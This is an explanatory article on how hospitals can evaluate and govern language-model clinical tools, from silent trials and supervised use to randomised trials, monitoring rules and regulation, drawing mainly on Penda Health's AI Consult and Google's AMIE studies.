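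The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms in more or less detail. The three models date from 2024 and were not reasoning models. Newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will help real users. Better conversation alone would not have been enough for the three models tested, because they chose the wrong course of action in over 40% of cases even when given all the facts.

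Google's randomised study *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether a more structured conversation with AI helps patients prepare for an appointment. It compared two structured agents with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Every group used AI, so the study can show which design works better but not whether patients are better off with AI than without it.

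### From silent running to routine use

A hospital can look for such problems with less risk by giving the model influence over care in stages.

| Stage | Who sees the model's output | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Only the evaluators | Whether the model works on today's patients and records |
| Supervised use | Patients or clinicians, with someone ready to step in | Whether people can use it safely |
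| Controlled trial | A randomly chosen group | Whether it improves care or health |
| Monitoring | Everyone who uses it | Whether it stays safe and useful |

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials, explains that they can reveal failures that tests on old records miss. For example, a laboratory result may arrive after the doctor has had to decide. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* used the same method to test a prediction model rather than a language model. The study ran the model silently on 1,052 hospital admissions over six months and compared its predictions with how long the children stayed.

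Testing a model on old records is weaker than a silent trial on live cases, though researchers sometimes use similar names for the two. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses the term "shadow-mode" for its comparison on 493 past admissions. The model's choices matched a set of prescribing rules better than the clinicians' did, but the article warns that this does not show any effect on patients' health and recommends a silent trial on live cases next.

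Hospitals have little guidance on how to run a silent evaluation. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. An emergency department with 20,000 arrivals a year would see 3,000 patients in about eight weeks, enough to look for serious errors as rare as one in 1,000 if doctors could read all the model's answers.

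Silent running can also continue after a tool goes live. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that at first 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal unresolved. Penda needed the silent group to see that clinicians who were shown the warnings were barely acting on them.

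The warnings contained useful information. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the final signal for diagnosis was red, compared with 20.5% where it was green.

### Supervised use

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's system for conversations with patients, at a Boston primary care clinic from April to November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their problem, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

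A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen. Four reasons for stopping a conversation were set in advance: danger to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the conversation, potential clinical harm, and a request from the patient. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to review all the data.

One hundred patients finished a conversation, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw their doctor. Supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors made remarks to patients three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

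AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list in 88 of the 98 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). Physicians who didn't know whose work they were rating judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The comparison wasn't independent, because the doctors had access to AMIE's suggestions before they wrote their own diagnoses, and the researchers then took the final diagnosis from the patients' charts. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed that final diagnosis. However, unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patients.

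The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. They needed a computer, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow. The results therefore combine data from both models.

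No clinic could afford to have a physician watch every conversation permanently, so in ordinary use the clinician who receives the advice is the supervisor. That clinician does not reliably reject harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which Penda's clinicians had asked an earlier version of AI Consult for advice. The advice contained a harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), and the clinician adopted it at least partly in 67 of those.

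Clinicians therefore followed more than half of the harmful recommendations, although across all visits, where most of the advice was good, they changed nothing 62% of the time. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits, so on paper the benefits and dangers were about equally common.

Some of the model's mistakes were specific to the local setting. It read "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A benchmark from another country would be unlikely to catch either error.

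The results of a review also depend on who does it. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 uses of the same version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the staff's standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been less than one in 1,000. The cases may have differed, but the staff probably also applied a more lenient standard than the later reviewers. A hospital should have people outside the project review at least some of the answers.

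### Controlled trials

Penda's clinics have since provided the fullest evidence on whether a language model improves care. In the rollout that Korom and colleagues studied, 57 clinicians had AI Consult and 49 didn't. The paper's group totals add up to 39,579 visits, though its abstract gives 39,849. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 14. In the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians to act on the warnings, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance.

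The raters saw only the written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

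A later trial measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six family physicians judged the outcomes without knowing which group each patient was in.

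Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear effect on health. The hint of a benefit depends on the statistical model, since the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 24 patients to the control group and 329 to the AI group.

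The notes did improve again. The odds that a reviewer judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the result for treatment plans was almost the same. Better notes may not have led to better health because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

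Choosing what to measure is hard in every such trial. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that outcomes closely tied to the model's advice tend to matter less to patients, while outcomes such as death depend on many things besides that advice. In the emergency department, a useful compromise might be the time until a patient with a dangerous condition gets the right treatment.

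Randomised trials are becoming more common. In March 2025, *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* found 23 relevant trials on a US register, none with reported results. By February 2026, journals had published trials of a chatbot for specialist referrals, a primary care chatbot designed with local communities, and AMIE as an aid in complex heart disease.

### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

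A trial tests one version of a model under one set of conditions, but developers later release new versions and hospitals edit the instructions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends continuous checking rather than a single approval. Clinicians may also stop using a tool, which limits its benefit however well it performs in tests. In *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in an emergency department, the tool was introduced safely, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

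Penda's main measure was the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal. Managers told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and local champions coached them. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

Such a target can also push clinicians to follow bad advice. In the randomised trial, reviewers judged 42 of 1,000 red warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who rightly ignored one of these would look worse on Penda's measure. But ignoring good advice was a more common mistake. The reviewers considered clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

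*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) used clinicians' feedback to track, over four and a half months, whether they accepted answers from a model built into a hospital's record system. Acceptance shows whether a tool is useful to clinicians, but it can't replace a safety check, because Penda's clinicians also accepted most of the harmful recommendations.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. In the randomised trial at Penda, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Investigators had to report every death or other serious event to the board within 48 hours. They reported 33 such events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool.

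The emergency department could set a numerical rule for suspending the model before it starts using it. Suppose it accepts unsafe advice in 4% of answers, provided doctors check them, and reviews 50 random answers a week, of which it would expect two to be unsafe. If it suspends the model whenever reviewers find six or more unsafe answers in a week, it will have a false alarm about once in 70 weeks while the rate stays at 4%. If the rate triples to 12%, it has a 56% chance of detecting the change in the first week and an 81% chance within two. The department should also suspend the model after any case of serious harm until someone has established the cause.

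### What regulators require

Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK decide whether software is a medical device mainly by what its developer says it is for. Software sold for diagnosing patients normally counts as one. A general chatbot whose developer tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis usually doesn't, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

In the US, a 2016 law exempted some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and must let professionals review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the advice itself. A model that gives emergency doctors a list of diagnoses with reasons might meet those conditions, and its developer would then not need FDA clearance.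 If software does count as a medical device, the developer can often get clearance by showing that it is equivalent to a product already on sale, sometimes without a clinical trial.

According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a US ethics board has to decide whether an AI system is a medical device even before researchers run it silently.

The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 is stricter. It generally requires an independent body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and the developer must provide clinical evidence that the software achieves its stated purpose. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in such devices as high-risk and adds requirements for risk management, training data, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027.

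In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces regulations from 2002 that follow older EU directives. The regulations have let developers place a lot of software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Authorities in all three places have been revising their rules, so a hospital needs to check the current text.

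None of these laws distinguishes between evidence from clinical cases and evidence from knowledge questions. EU law comes closest because it requires clinical evidence to match the product's purpose, and an exam score is poor evidence that a tool can diagnose patients as they arrive. But developers can choose how to provide that evidence, and no rule sets a minimum pass rate on clinical cases.

Other countries may not review such a tool as a device. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The randomised trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission, but these approvals covered the study and did not license the product.

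Hospitals therefore have to set many of the requirements themselves. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes how Duke University's health system did so for Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records. Duke ran a randomised trial from September to December 2025, followed by a security review in which testers tried and failed to extract other patients' data. Duke's compliance office and its committee for decision-support software approved Scout in April 2026. Selected departments got access while the reviews were still under way.

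### The cost of waiting

The case for strict testing is that some errors, such as the harmful advice in Penda's early version, went unnoticed until someone looked for them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe enough to support clinical decisions autonomously. The Oxford results support similar caution about chatbots for the public, whose advice reaches patients without a clinician checking it.

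Waiting can also harm patients, especially where doctors are few. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to ask. In the safety review of Penda's early tool, 137 of the 1,469 notes (9%) contained a severe or life-threatening risk before the model gave any advice. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

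One such case can't show how much harm a delay does, but the randomised trial gives a rough range. Its best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with plausible values from 13 fewer to one more. At Penda, which has 400,000 visits a year, a year's delay might have meant 2,000 extra treatment failures. The plausible range runs from 5,200 extra to 400 fewer, so the trial could be used to argue for or against a delay.

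How strict the rules are should depend on what happens when the model is wrong and on what care patients would get without it. A tool that warns a clinician about a possible mistake can reasonably go into supervised use on less evidence than a chatbot that tells people whether to call an ambulance. Testing doesn't always delay adoption. Few hospitals can train all their staff at once, so some clinicians will get a new tool before others. If the hospital chooses the first group at random, as Penda did, the rollout becomes a controlled trial.
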